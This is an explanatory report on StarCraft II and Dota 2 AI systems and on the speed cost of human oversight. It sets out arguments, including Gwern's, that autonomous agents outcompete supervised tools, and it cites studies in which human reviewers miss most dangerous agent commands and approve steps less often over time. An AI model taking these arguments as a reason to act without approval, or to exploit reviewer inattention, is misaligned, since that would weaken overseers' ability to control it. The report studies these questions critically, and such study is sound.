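# Real-time strategy game AI and the speed cost of keeping humans in the loop

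## The games, the two systems and the question

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games in which players command armies or heroes in real time, and professionals compete in both for prize money. In 2018 and 2019, two artificial intelligence (AI) systems, DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI's OpenAI Five, beat some of the best professionals at StarCraft II and Dota 2 respectively. Critics replied that the systems had won by acting faster and more precisely than people can.

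The complaint matters outside games because a common proposal for keeping AI safe is to have a person choose or approve its actions, which takes time. If speed can win a fast contest, an AI that acts on its own should beat an equally capable AI that has to wait for a person, and anyone with a rival has a reason to let their AI act alone. Whether the matches support that claim depends on what the two games require of a player and which kind of speed each rewards.

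### How the games work

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units and buildings) and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research and an army to attack the other base. A player loses when all their buildings are gone, typically after about ten minutes.

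Players in a real-time strategy game act at the same time instead of taking turns. A chess position stays the same while a player thinks, but in StarCraft the enemy's soldiers keep marching and its factories keep producing, so a player who thinks for five seconds gives the opponent five seconds to act without a response. A StarCraft player also issues thousands of commands in a game, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step.

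Players also act on partial information. According to the *Game Guide* from Blizzard, the game's maker, a "fog of war" covers everything outside the sight range of a player's own units and buildings. Players can still see explored ground through the fog, but not enemy troops moving across it. To find those troops, they have to send a unit to look, which they call scouting. Human players are also limited by the screen, which shows only one part of the map at a time, next to a small overview. A player watching a battle therefore cannot closely watch the base, even though no fog covers it.

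Dota 2 also runs in real time and has the same kind of fog, but each player controls a single "hero" with its own abilities. Two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Streams of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, walk towards the enemy base. Heroes collect gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make them stronger. A team wins by destroying the central building of the enemy base, the "ancient", and a game takes about 45 minutes.

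A StarCraft player may have a hundred units and buildings to command, while a Dota player has one hero. In a footnote to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI's paper on its system, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) write that the key measure of dexterity is actions per minute in StarCraft, because so many units need orders, and reaction time in Dota 2. A Dota player can usually give orders fast enough but can lose a fight by reacting late, for instance when an enemy hero steps out of the fog and begins a spell that will freeze its target in place. StarCraft players have to react too, so the difference is one of degree. Still, the charge that an AI was faster means something different in each game and needs different evidence.

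StarCraft's makers also designed the game for human players with limited dexterity and reflexes, as Vinyals and colleagues point out, and removing those limits changes what kind of game it is.

### Measuring speed

Actions per minute (APM) is the number of commands a player issues in a minute, useful or not. A player who selects a squad, orders it to attack, selects the main base and orders a new worker in ten seconds has issued four commands, a rate of 24 APM. Professional players manage several hundred.

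Much of that count is noise. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), written for the research group AI Impacts, Rick Korzekwa reports averaging 50 APM in an ordinary match against the game's built-in opponent. He then played another match while needlessly clicking and switching between groups of units. His average rose to 130, but the two matches went about equally well. Holding down a key can raise the count further, because the keyboard repeats the command many times a second.

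Effective actions per minute (EPM), the game's own count of commands with the redundant ones removed, is meant to correct for this. A player who orders a squad to the same spot five times within a second adds five to the APM count but only one to EPM. Deciding which commands are redundant takes judgment, and different programs use different rules. Sc2gears, a program for analysing recorded matches, discards an order repeated within about 0.4 seconds and a purchase cancelled within about 0.8 seconds, among other things, according to its manual page *APM Types*. *APM Types* also says that Blizzard's formula misses key aspects of what makes an action effective, and that some versions of StarCraft II swapped the labels of the two figures. Some repeated commands are useful, because on a poor connection repeating a command makes the game more likely to carry it out, as Liquipedia's *Actions per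 Minute* notes.

EPM also ignores accuracy, which is a larger problem for this report. It counts a click on exactly the right soldier in a crowd the same as a click on empty ground nearby. Two players with equal EPM may therefore differ greatly in what their actions achieve, and EPM will understate the effective speed of a computer that never misses.

Reaction time is the time between an event appearing in the game and the player's first action in response. People typically take about 250 milliseconds in the simplest case, pressing a button when a light comes on. *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances* reports this median for its healthy volunteers, half of whom fell between 228 and 270 milliseconds. A Dota player who sees a spell starting has to recognise it, choose a reply and aim it. Berner and colleagues use 250 milliseconds as their human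 benchmark, but say it probably understates reaction times in a real match.

Players divide these actions into micro and macro. Micro is the moment-to-moment control of individual units, especially in combat. Liquipedia's *Micro and Macro*, a guide to the original StarCraft, gives the standard example: it is better to finish a battle with four half-dead Dragoons (a kind of walking gun) than with two healthy ones and two destroyed. The army has taken the same total damage in both cases, but a damaged Dragoon shoots as hard as a healthy one, so four Dragoons still have twice the firepower of two. To keep all four alive, the player has to pull each one out of the line just before it dies, one order at a time.

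Macro means managing the economy, production and overall plan. A player with good macro keeps every factory busy and opens a second base early enough to pay for a bigger army later. Most of these decisions can wait a few seconds without much harm.

Micro and macro compete for a player's attention. While a player rescues Dragoons, the production buildings stand idle, and a player busy with macro may leave units to fight without direction. Liquipedia advises putting macro first because, of two players with equal attention and equal APM, the one who tends the economy ends up with more units and can usually overwhelm the better fighter. If both players put macro first, the outcome depends on the battles. This advice assumes that attention is scarce, and a player with attention to spare, human or otherwise, would not have to choose between the two.

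### Tools, agents and people in the loop

A standard account in AI safety of an AI that advises while a person acts comes from Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It appeared in his critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Both first use a set of data D to calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P. The agent then executes A, whereas the tool displays A to the user, along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well.

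Google Maps is Karnofsky's main example of a tool. It scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver may take it, change the settings or ignore it. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent when it spoke its answers, but it could have acted as a tool by listing its candidate answers with a score for each. Karnofsky thought nearly all software could run in either mode, and he preferred tools for safety, because people can review a proposed action before anything happens.

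A driver comparing routes at the kitchen table loses little by taking time to decide. Delay matters more in a quiz show with a buzzer, and more still in a StarCraft battle. Karnofsky's two-step scheme doesn't account for time. Gwern Branwen focuses on this omission in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing among other things that agents will displace tools because people are slow.

"Tool" and "agent" are also too coarse for this purpose, because a person can supervise an AI without approving each action. For example, eight of a player's Stalkers (Protoss machines that walk and shoot from a distance) might fight eight enemy Stalkers that concentrate their fire on one target at a time. The right response is to withdraw each targeted Stalker just before it dies.

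With a human in the loop, a person must choose or approve every action. The AI works out which Stalker to withdraw and highlights it, but the Stalker moves only when the player clicks. Suppose the player takes one second to notice, judge and click, and at the height of the fight a Stalker needs moving every half second. The player can then approve at best half of the proposals, and each approved order arrives a second late, by which time the Stalker may be dead. The speed penalty is the performance a system loses by waiting for a person in this way.

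With a human on the loop, the AI acts at once while a person watches and can redirect or stop it, so the Stalkers step back on time. If reinforcements appear and the fight starts to look like a trap, the player orders a general retreat, and only that decision is made at human speed.

Under full autonomy, the AI withdraws the Stalkers and decides whether to keep fighting, and no one can intervene.

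Karnofsky's tool corresponds to the human in the loop. Karnofsky's agent covers both of the other arrangements, because in both the AI carries out its own choice without asking. Proof that tools are too slow for a StarCraft battle would therefore rule out having a person approve each order, but it would not show that people have to give up control of the battle. A person might still approve a plan in advance, such as "hold this ramp and pull back anything below half health", and let the machine carry it out.

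### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

AlphaStar is a neural network that learned StarCraft II by imitating recorded human games and then by playing against many versions of itself. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by five games to none (DeepMind, *AlphaStar*, 2019). A later version played anonymously on the game's public European server in 2019 and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

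OpenAI Five is a team of five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. It learned Dota 2 over ten months, almost entirely by playing against itself. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Berner and colleagues report that it then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against members of the public.

Both systems were agents in Karnofsky's sense. Once a game had begun, no person approved their moves.

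### Two questions

These matches raise two questions: whether the AI made better decisions than the people it beat, and whether waiting for a person would have made it lose. People arguing about the matches often treat these as one question, but any combination of answers is possible.

An AI with mediocre plans might win every battle by rescuing its units with inhuman precision. It would not have made better strategic decisions than its opponent, and it would lose its advantage if it had to wait for a person's approval. Other wins could come from better strategy. In training, for example, some versions of AlphaStar built more workers than a base would normally hold, to strengthen their economy. If a choice like that wins a game, the AI has made a better decision than its opponent, and waiting several seconds for a person to approve it would have made almost no difference. Most real games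 will involve both kinds of advantage, so it matters how much of the winning margin came from decisions that could wait.

Korzekwa was asking the first question when he examined AlphaStar's speed. He reasoned that computers were already known to be fast at whatever they can do, so the interesting news would be an AI that makes better decisions than people. The second question matters at least as much to anyone weighing human oversight, but the matches are poorly suited to answering it. TLO, MaNa and OG played without an AI proposing moves, so none of the matches compared an agent with a person in charge of an AI tool.

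Suppose an AI acting alone beats a certain professional in 90 games out of 100, then plays another 100 games against the same professional but must wait for a person to approve every action. It might win 85, which would mean the approval step weakens its play only a little, or 20, which would mean the step weakens it severely. It might even win 95, if the person approving the moves catches blunders the AI would otherwise have made. The original score of 90 is compatible with all three results. Telling them apart requires a match in which the same AI plays both with and without human approval.

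## The argument that waiting for a person loses fast contests

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen gives two kinds of reason to expect agents to displace tools. One concerns learning and intelligence. The other is the economic argument that machines keep getting faster while people do not, so a competitor who removes the person from the loop pulls ahead.

People on internet forums had made the same point before. Some replied to Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that in share trading, a program that advises a human trader would lose to programs that trade by themselves within milliseconds. Another commenter imagined an AI that writes an advertisement every few seconds for a manager who needs a minute to judge each one. The manager can let the AI sit idle most of the time, which the commenter called a speed penalty, or approve whole campaigns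 instead of judging single advertisements.

Neither Gwern nor the commenters numbered their premises, but the argument needs four:

1. A person who must approve a decision adds delay to it.
2. In a fast contest, that delay loses.
3. The AI's unsupervised choices are good enough that speed is worth more than review.
4. The person cannot move to slower decisions without losing the benefit of oversight.

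If all four premises hold, agents will displace supervised tools wherever contests are fast. Premise 4 is easy to overlook. The manager who approves campaigns avoids most of the delay, so the argument applies to that manager only if approving campaigns is a poor substitute for approving advertisements.

### Amdahl's law

Gwern's reasoning about delay rests on Amdahl's law. As Electric's *Amdahl's Law for AI Agents* (2026) recounts, Gene Amdahl observed in 1967 that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits how much parallel computing can speed up the whole. The same arithmetic applies to any process in which some steps get faster and others don't. If a fraction p of the total time becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

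S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

S never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large k becomes. Speeding up a step that takes a tenth of the time can therefore raise output by at most 11%.

In Gwern's main case, a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision. Here p is 0.5, so no improvement to the program can make decisions more than twice as fast. If a decision takes two seconds, one for the machine and one for the person, a machine ten times faster cuts the total to 1.1 seconds, and one a hundred times faster cuts it to 1.01.

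If two firms use the same machine but one also waits 1 second for a human overseer, the supervised firm takes twice as long as its rival when the machine takes 1 second. It takes 11 times as long when the machine takes 0.1 seconds, and 101 times as long when the machine takes 0.01 seconds. The same 1-second wait therefore puts the supervised firm further behind, in relative terms, each time the machine gets faster. Gwern expects this to push firms towards replacing the overseer, even with an AI that is worse in other respects.

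Ratios like these can mislead in a game. StarCraft II advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds, so deciding in 10 milliseconds gains almost nothing over deciding in 40. The supervised player's disadvantage comes from the absolute delay, which is about a second in this example and stays the same however fast the machine becomes. Amdahl's law also gives no reason to think that the faster side wins. The calculation assumes, too, that every decision passes through the person.

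### Measuring the speed penalty

Waiting for a person does two things to an AI's play: its actions arrive late, and someone may change them. The speed penalty covers only the lateness. To measure it, an experimenter would need the same AI to play the same opponents under three conditions:

- **Unsupervised:** the AI acts at once and wins a share U of its games.
- **Delayed:** each action waits as long as a person would take, then goes through unchanged. The AI wins a share D.
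- **Reviewed:** a person takes that time and may reject or alter the action. The AI wins a share R.

The speed penalty is U − D, and the value of review is R − D. Supervision improves the results only if the value of review is larger than the penalty, meaning R is larger than U.

Suppose the AI wins 90% of its games unsupervised, 70% with the delay alone, and 78% with the delay and a reviewer. The delay lowers the win rate by 20 percentage points, and the review raises it by 8. Comparing only the first and last figures would show a 12-point drop, but not whether the reviewer was slow and useful or quick and harmful. The difference matters because a slow and useful reviewer should look at fewer decisions, while a harmful one should stop reviewing.

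### One supervisor in a StarCraft battle

Suppose AlphaStar is in a battle, acting at its cap of 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, and one supervisor must approve the actions in turn. If each approval takes 250 milliseconds, the supervisor can approve 5 / 0.25 = 20 of them, but that is only a simple human reaction time and leaves no time to consider what each action is. If the supervisor takes one second to think about each action, they can approve only 5, and the other 17 are left waiting.

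The wait comes on top of AlphaStar's own delay of about 110 milliseconds between seeing something and acting on it.

| Arrangement | Most actions possible in five seconds | Delay before an action, with no queue |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 22 | 110 ms |
| Each action approved in 250 ms | 20 | 360 ms |
| Each action approved in one second | 5 | 1,110 ms |
| One plan approved each minute | 22 | 110 ms |

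A quick tap on a button more than triples the delay, and a second of thought multiplies it by ten. The delay grows further when proposals have to queue. If AlphaStar proposes its 22 actions evenly over five seconds and the supervisor spends a second on each, the last one goes through about 17 seconds after AlphaStar proposed it. The battle may be over by then, so a sensible design would discard old proposals and show the supervisor only the most urgent.

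AlphaStar sometimes plays below its cap. Vinyals and colleagues report that it looks at the game every 370 milliseconds on average, which gives it 13 or 14 chances to act in five seconds. A supervisor who just tapped a button to approve each action could keep up, but one who thought for a second each time would approve little more than a third of the actions.

Suppose the supervisor instead approves one plan a minute, such as holding a ramp and pulling back any unit below half health, and AlphaStar chooses and carries out the individual actions. If the supervisor spends ten seconds on each plan, AlphaStar keeps following the old one in the meantime, and wounded units still retreat after 110 milliseconds. Over a ten-minute game, the supervisor spends 100 seconds on ten decisions. If AlphaStar acted at its cap, approving every action at one second each would take 44 minutes.

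The penalty is now close to zero, although the supervisor thinks no faster than before. Some penalty remains because a change of plan can also be urgent, and the AI may lose its army during a ten-second wait. A human on the loop, who can order a retreat at any moment, reduces that risk.

The speed penalty therefore depends on which decisions wait for a person and how much each loses by waiting. Macro decisions usually lose far less than micro decisions.

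### Does delay lose?

*On Latency and Player Actions in Online Games* (Claypool and Claypool, 2006) classifies player actions by deadline, meaning how soon an action must be complete, and by the precision they require. Firing a sniper rifle at a running target has a tight deadline and needs high precision, so even a short delay spoils the shot. Sending troops across a map can tolerate a much longer delay.

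Earlier experiments suggest that players can tolerate about 100 milliseconds of delay in first-person shooters and racing games, 500 in sports and role-playing games, and 1,000 in strategy games. In one shooter, 100 milliseconds of delay cut accuracy with a high-precision weapon by about 35%.

The figure for strategy games draws on a direct test of premise 2. In *The Effect of Latency on User Performance in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Claypool had pairs of people play three such games while he delayed one player's connection, by up to 3.5 seconds in some tests. He built separate maps for constructing a base, exploring and fighting. In Warcraft III, the longest delays added at most 14 seconds, or roughly 3%, to a construction task of about eight minutes. Exploration slowed more, taking about six seconds longer for every 100 milliseconds of delay, because players had to steer a unit along a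 winding path.

In the Warcraft battles, delay explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap between the two armies' scores. With a full second of delay, the delayed player lost about one more unit. Claypool considers that insignificant in the large battles typical of the game. But his test armies had only twelve units each, and losing one could decide an even fight.

With delays above half a second, players also mostly stopped splitting their armies to outflank the enemy and kept their troops together. Claypool observed that strategies built on heavy micro were more sensitive to delay, and this is the kind of play in which AlphaStar's critics thought it had an unfair advantage.

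These results count against premise 2 as a general claim about strategy games, but they don't settle it for an AI under supervision. The delayed players could still issue orders as often as they liked, but every order arrived late. A supervisor who approves actions one at a time not only delays them but also limits how many get through. That limit matters separately, since Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar played worse when they lowered its action cap. Claypool's players also faced other people, who were too slow to punish every late response.

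Delay has hurt AI players much more in faster games. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes fighting-game agents that normally reacted within two frames, or 33 milliseconds. The researchers could still train fairly strong agents with delays of two or four frames, but performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames, or 100 to 167 milliseconds. They suspected that slower reactions caused only part of the drop, because a delay also separates an action from its reward, which makes it harder for the agent to learn which actions worked.

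*At Human Speed* (2018) supports the idea that agents can learn to cope with delay. Performance again fell drastically as the delay grew, both in the same fighting game and in a set of Atari games. The researchers then gave their agents a model that predicted the game's state when an action would take effect. With this model, the agents could challenge world-class players under a delay similar to human reaction time. An AI whose supervisor needed a second to respond could likewise propose moves for the position it predicted a second ahead, although an opponent can do many hard-to-predict things in that time.

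A better decision is sometimes worth a delay. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) tested language models in a fighting game and a trading simulation, and found that balancing speed against decision quality worked better than answering as fast as possible. For supervised play, the informative experiment would compare the unsupervised and delayed conditions across a range of delays, include the one-at-a-time queue, and report micro and macro decisions separately.

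### What review is worth

Amdahl's law has no term for mistakes, and catching mistakes is the reason for having a reviewer. For a single action, review is worth the wait when

e × c × L > w

Here e is the chance that the AI's proposal is a serious mistake, c is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss the mistake would cause, and w is the combined loss from waiting and from any good actions the reviewer wrongly blocks.

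Suppose one in 1,000 of the AI's proposed actions would throw away an army worth 2,000 resources. A reviewer who caught every such mistake would save an average of 2 resources per action, so review would be worthwhile if waiting lost 1 resource per action. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the mistakes would save only about 0.27 per action, and the AI would do better without review.

The 13.6% comes from an experiment on programming, not games. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used its programming agent, Claude Code, and had to approve the agent's commands before they ran. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

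Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing such approvals with an automated check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, and people guarding their own work might be more careful. Still, the decline over a session is a bad sign for supervising a StarCraft battle action by action, since a supervisor approving one action a second would handle more than 50 requests within a minute.

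*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers do badly partly because they have to judge each step as an expert would, keep track of a plan with many steps, and remember what the agent has already done. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that reviews get worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. Shortening the wait therefore also lowers the chance of catching a mistake. A supervisor who takes 250 milliseconds keeps w small, but c will be close to zero.

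Gwern accepts that the quality of the AI matters, and expects agents to win "unless they're considerably worse". Gwern also predicts that human review will lose value over time, because AIs will make fewer mistakes as they improve and people who rely on them will lose the skill to check them. Those people may then introduce more errors than they remove, as Gwern says happened in computer-assisted chess.

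That prediction is plausible for a game, where the worst mistake loses one match. Elsewhere L can be far larger, and the risk of a rare, irreversible mistake may justify long waits. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of very bad outcomes could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the competitive pressure to remain.

An experimenter could test premise 3 by planting known blunders among an AI's proposed moves, then counting how many blunders and how many good moves the reviewer blocks. The experimenter would have to measure the AI's own rate of serious mistakes from its unsupervised games.

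### Moving the person to slower decisions

Approving high-level plans avoids most of the delay, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the person approving them cannot catch an error in a low-level detail. In StarCraft, for example, a supervisor who has approved a plan to hold the ramp won't notice AlphaStar sending a wounded Stalker back into enemy fire.

How much that matters depends on where the AI makes its serious mistakes. If it handles individual units almost perfectly but sometimes marches its whole army into a trap, a supervisor who reviews its plans keeps most of the benefit of oversight, and premise 4 fails. The premise is much stronger for a programming agent that plans sensibly but occasionally deletes the wrong file.

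People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The comparison is rough, because users may reject a harmless plan when they prefer another one, and most single actions are probably safe. But users who reject that many plans are probably reading at least some of them.

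Users also become less likely to approve each step as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of steps at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%.

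*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the study as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. That fairly describes what users did, but the figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when an agent takes consequential actions that no one can reverse. A person who approves plans may therefore still need to approve a few individual actions in advance. In StarCraft, these might include committing the whole army to an attack, which happens rarely enough that a second's delay does little harm. Decisions that are both urgent and irreversible, such as whether to chase a retreating army before it gets away, are more difficult because the person must either delay the action or leave it to the AI.

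## AlphaStar's first matches and the dispute over its speed

DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa to better decisions, while many StarCraft players credited its speed. One critic argued that this speed came from imitating the human players it learned from.

### Imitation, then a league of copies

AlphaStar's network takes in a list of visible units, with properties such as position and health, and outputs commands. DeepMind trained it in two stages. In the first, the network learned to predict a player's next action from anonymized recordings of human games that Blizzard had released.

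Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, explained in an April 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Oriol Vinyals*) why starting from random play would have been close to hopeless. Workers mine on their own, so almost any random command early in the game does harm by pulling one away. To open a second base, a player must pick a worker, send it to the right spot, place the building, wait, and move more workers over. Random clicking almost never produces that sequence, so the agent never learns that a second base helps.

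The recordings came from players with a match-making rating (MMR) of about 3,500 or more. MMR works like a chess rating, and the best players in the world are rated around 7,000. DeepMind also gave the network each player's skill level as an input, so that it could later set the level of play. When set to play at 3,000, the network ran a worse economy and issued fewer actions per minute. It fell well short of the 6,000 setting, performing like a middling amateur. DeepMind reports that this first agent beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games.

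The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the network plays games and is trained to repeat the choices that led to wins. An agent that only plays its latest self tends to get stuck on a few strategies or forget how to beat old ones. DeepMind therefore set up a league, regularly freezing copies of the agents to keep as opponents while new copies branched off and went on learning. It also gave the agents different aims. One might have to beat a single rival and another the whole field, and one agent got double the reward for a win in which it had built at least one Disruptor, a unit that fires a slow explosive charge.

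Early in the league, agents favoured risky surprise attacks. Later agents learned to stop these and built stronger economies. After 14 days, the most experienced agents had played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft, or about 10 million games. DeepMind then chose a mixture of agents that was as hard as possible to exploit.

By imitating human players, AlphaStar learned to click at a roughly human rate and picked up human habits, such as ordering a unit to the same spot several times. League training preserved some of this resemblance because DeepMind included a term that kept the agents trying human-like behaviour part of the time. But Vinyals said there was almost no guarantee that the agents' actions would not become more precise or more frequent once they played each other.

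AlphaStar's agents could learn strategies that rely on speed even though every opponent in their league was equally fast, contrary to what a commenter in the forum thread *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* thought. Speed changes what each unit is worth, even when both sides have it. A Stalker that always steps back just before it dies is worth more than one that often steps back too late, so agents that control Stalkers almost perfectly will learn to build a lot of them. That army will be stronger than it looks to a human opponent.

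### Ten wins and a loss

AlphaStar played TLO on 12 December 2018 and won all five games. Vinyals had expected it to lose 5–0. TLO was a professional Zerg player but had to play as Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. He was still a Grandmaster with Protoss.

A week later, after more training, AlphaStar played MaNa, whom DeepMind ranked among the world's ten strongest Protoss players, and again won 5–0. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on a single map. DeepMind described the matches as free of game restrictions, but The Escapist objected that the human players faced many restrictions, since they had to play AlphaStar's race.

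TLO and MaNa also faced a different agent in each game, so a weakness they spotted in one game might not exist in the next. MaNa later said that AlphaStar's biggest advantage was how little he knew about it. When he saw it building many soldiers and little advanced technology, he expected an all-out attack within a minute, as he would from a person, so he spent too much on defence and neglected his economy. AlphaStar always kept enough of an economy to carry on if its attack failed. Some of its margin may therefore have come from surprise, which would fade as opponents got to know it.

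DeepMind kept the results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. During the broadcast, MaNa played one more game and beat a new version that had to use a camera interface. Newcomb (2019), in *Have Hope, Humanity*, reported the total as one human win in eleven games. A reader of the esports news item *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) objected to combining the games. The version that saw the whole map had won all ten of its games, and the version with a camera had lost its only game.

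### How a low average can hide a burst

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute in these matches, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and that it took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it observed. From these figures, and from the camera version's strength in internal tests, DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better macro and micro decisions rather than a higher click rate, faster reactions or its view of the map.

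TLO's APM figure is a poor measure of how fast he played. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note saying that rapid-fire keys and the way he managed his groups of units had inflated it. DeepMind also conceded that AlphaStar's effective APM sometimes exceeded both players' in bursts.

The delay is less reassuring than it looks, too. David Silver, another of the project's leaders, broke it down into an average of 250 milliseconds between one look at the game and the next, 50 for the network to choose an action, and 50 for communication with the game. An enemy that appeared just before a look could therefore draw a response in about 100 milliseconds. (The 110 milliseconds that Vinyals and colleagues give for the later version leaves out the wait between looks, so it does not mean that AlphaStar had become three times faster.)

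The caps on AlphaStar's actions matter more to the dispute. Vinyals stated them the day after the broadcast, while answering questions from the public. The system dropped any action that exceeded them.

| Time window | Cap as a rate | Most actions allowed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

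Suppose AlphaStar takes one action a second for 55 seconds, then 50 actions in the last five seconds of the minute. It averages 105 APM for the minute, far below MaNa's usual rate, and stays within every cap. But it acts every 100 milliseconds during those last five seconds, and if the decisive battle happens then, its speed in the other 55 hardly matters. A supervisor who approves each action with a 250-millisecond tap could allow only 20 of the 50.

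The caps also allowed such bursts to repeat. An agent could spend half of a long battle at 600 APM by alternating five seconds at that speed with five seconds of rest. It would then take at most 100 actions in any 15 seconds, 150 in any 30 and 300 in a minute.

AlphaStar had no cap on its actions over periods shorter than five seconds. At 50 milliseconds per choice, the network could probably have used the 50 actions it was allowed in five seconds in about 2.5 seconds, a rate of 1,200 APM. Viewers of the broadcast saw the game's APM counter go above 1,000 during fights. Vinyals replied that Blizzard's counter counts some actions more than once, so the counter alone doesn't show how fast AlphaStar was acting.

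Vinyals said DeepMind based the caps on human statistics and consulted TLO and Blizzard about APM. But human totals include many wasted actions. Vinyals thought a good professional might make 300 precise actions a minute but probably not 800, although people do reach 800 when they warm up their fingers or repeat commands. A cap that allows for wasted clicks favors a player that wastes few. In April, Vinyals said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the cutoff was "probably set a bit too high".

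The episode still influences accounts of game AI. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) states that AI systems in StarCraft II and Dota 2 frequently exceed a professional norm of around 300 actions per minute. AlphaStar exceeded that rate in bursts, but its average was lower.

### Korzekwa's replay analysis

DeepMind released recordings of all eleven games. A StarCraft recording lists every command each player gave, so anyone can count the commands and watch their effects. Korzekwa used the recordings to find out what each side was doing when it gave commands fastest.

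In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa averaged 270. Over their busiest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 APM and MaNa reached 615.

MaNa hit his peak speed early in the game, when little was happening. He was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, mostly without giving either a new order. Korzekwa guessed that MaNa was warming up his fingers or trying to watch two things at once.

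AlphaStar hit its peak near the end, in the battle that probably won the game. It moved its units into MaNa's base while keeping them away from dangerous spots, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable enemies, and used a special ability to lift some of MaNa's units off the ground and disable them. Once most of the defenders were dead, it turned part of its army on MaNa's workers. It also kept production going at home during the battle.

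One game could be unusual, so Korzekwa compared AlphaStar's five games against MaNa with 15 recordings of professional matches between people. He asked StarCraft fans on Reddit to name fast players. For each player, he noted the three highest five-second peaks and two to four other five-second stretches of fighting, and he watched the peaks to judge whether the player was mainly in combat.

Outside combat, the professionals often peaked at 550 to 600 APM. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, or about 17 to 29 actions in five seconds, and one professional won a match with a combat peak of 215. A few combat peaks went much higher, but these included commands unrelated to the fighting. In one 600-APM burst by Serral, then a leading player, about a third of the actions came from holding down a key to turn larvae into soldiers. Korzekwa was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to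 450 APM in pure combat.

AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and it stayed above 500 APM for longer than five seconds on six occasions. It peaked at nearly 500 APM or higher in each of its wins over MaNa. Korzekwa saw no missed clicks or useless repetition in these bursts.

He listed five weaknesses in the method:

- The Reddit suggestions may have missed the fastest players or matches.
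- He decided by eye what counted as combat, and he is not an expert player.
- His software sometimes placed events a few seconds from where they happened, which matters when the unit of measurement is five seconds.
- Five seconds is a somewhat arbitrary length.
- The software left out some actions, such as camera movements, and he had not checked exactly which.

The timing errors could have moved individual peaks in or out of combat, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as 350 to 500. The selection of players is a bigger problem, because the sample may have missed a few very fast fighters who would narrow the gap. Even so, AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa, and adding faster players to the sample would not change how fast those two played.

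### Did speed decide the matches?

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but thought this was harder to establish than many critics assumed. His counts show that AlphaStar was faster in combat, but not what would have happened if it had been slower.

When asked whether decisions or mechanics had won the games, MaNa agreed with the critics that it was mechanics, and pointed out that AlphaStar had come out ahead whenever the armies were similar in size. The most quoted example is the fourth game, in which MaNa had built many Immortals, heavily armoured walkers that normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar surrounded him with Stalkers on three sides, too far apart to fit on one human screen, and kept pulling damaged ones out of range on all three sides at once. A person with the same army and plan would probably have lost.

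Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) identify AlphaStar's control of many units at once as the main criticism of the agent in *Leveling the Playing Field*. They also cite a reply by Huang, who thought it was good that the agent had found a strategy that suited its strengths, because DeepMind wants methods that solve real problems. Huang seems to grant that unit control helped AlphaStar, though whether speed won the contest is a separate question from whether the contest was fair.

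Older StarCraft programs are the best evidence that speed was not enough. Some issue tens of thousands of actions a minute and control dozens of units individually in ways no person can match, yet none had beaten a top professional. They lacked good judgment about what to build, when to expand and when to fight. AlphaStar must have had a fair amount of that judgment to get into battles that its control of individual units could win.

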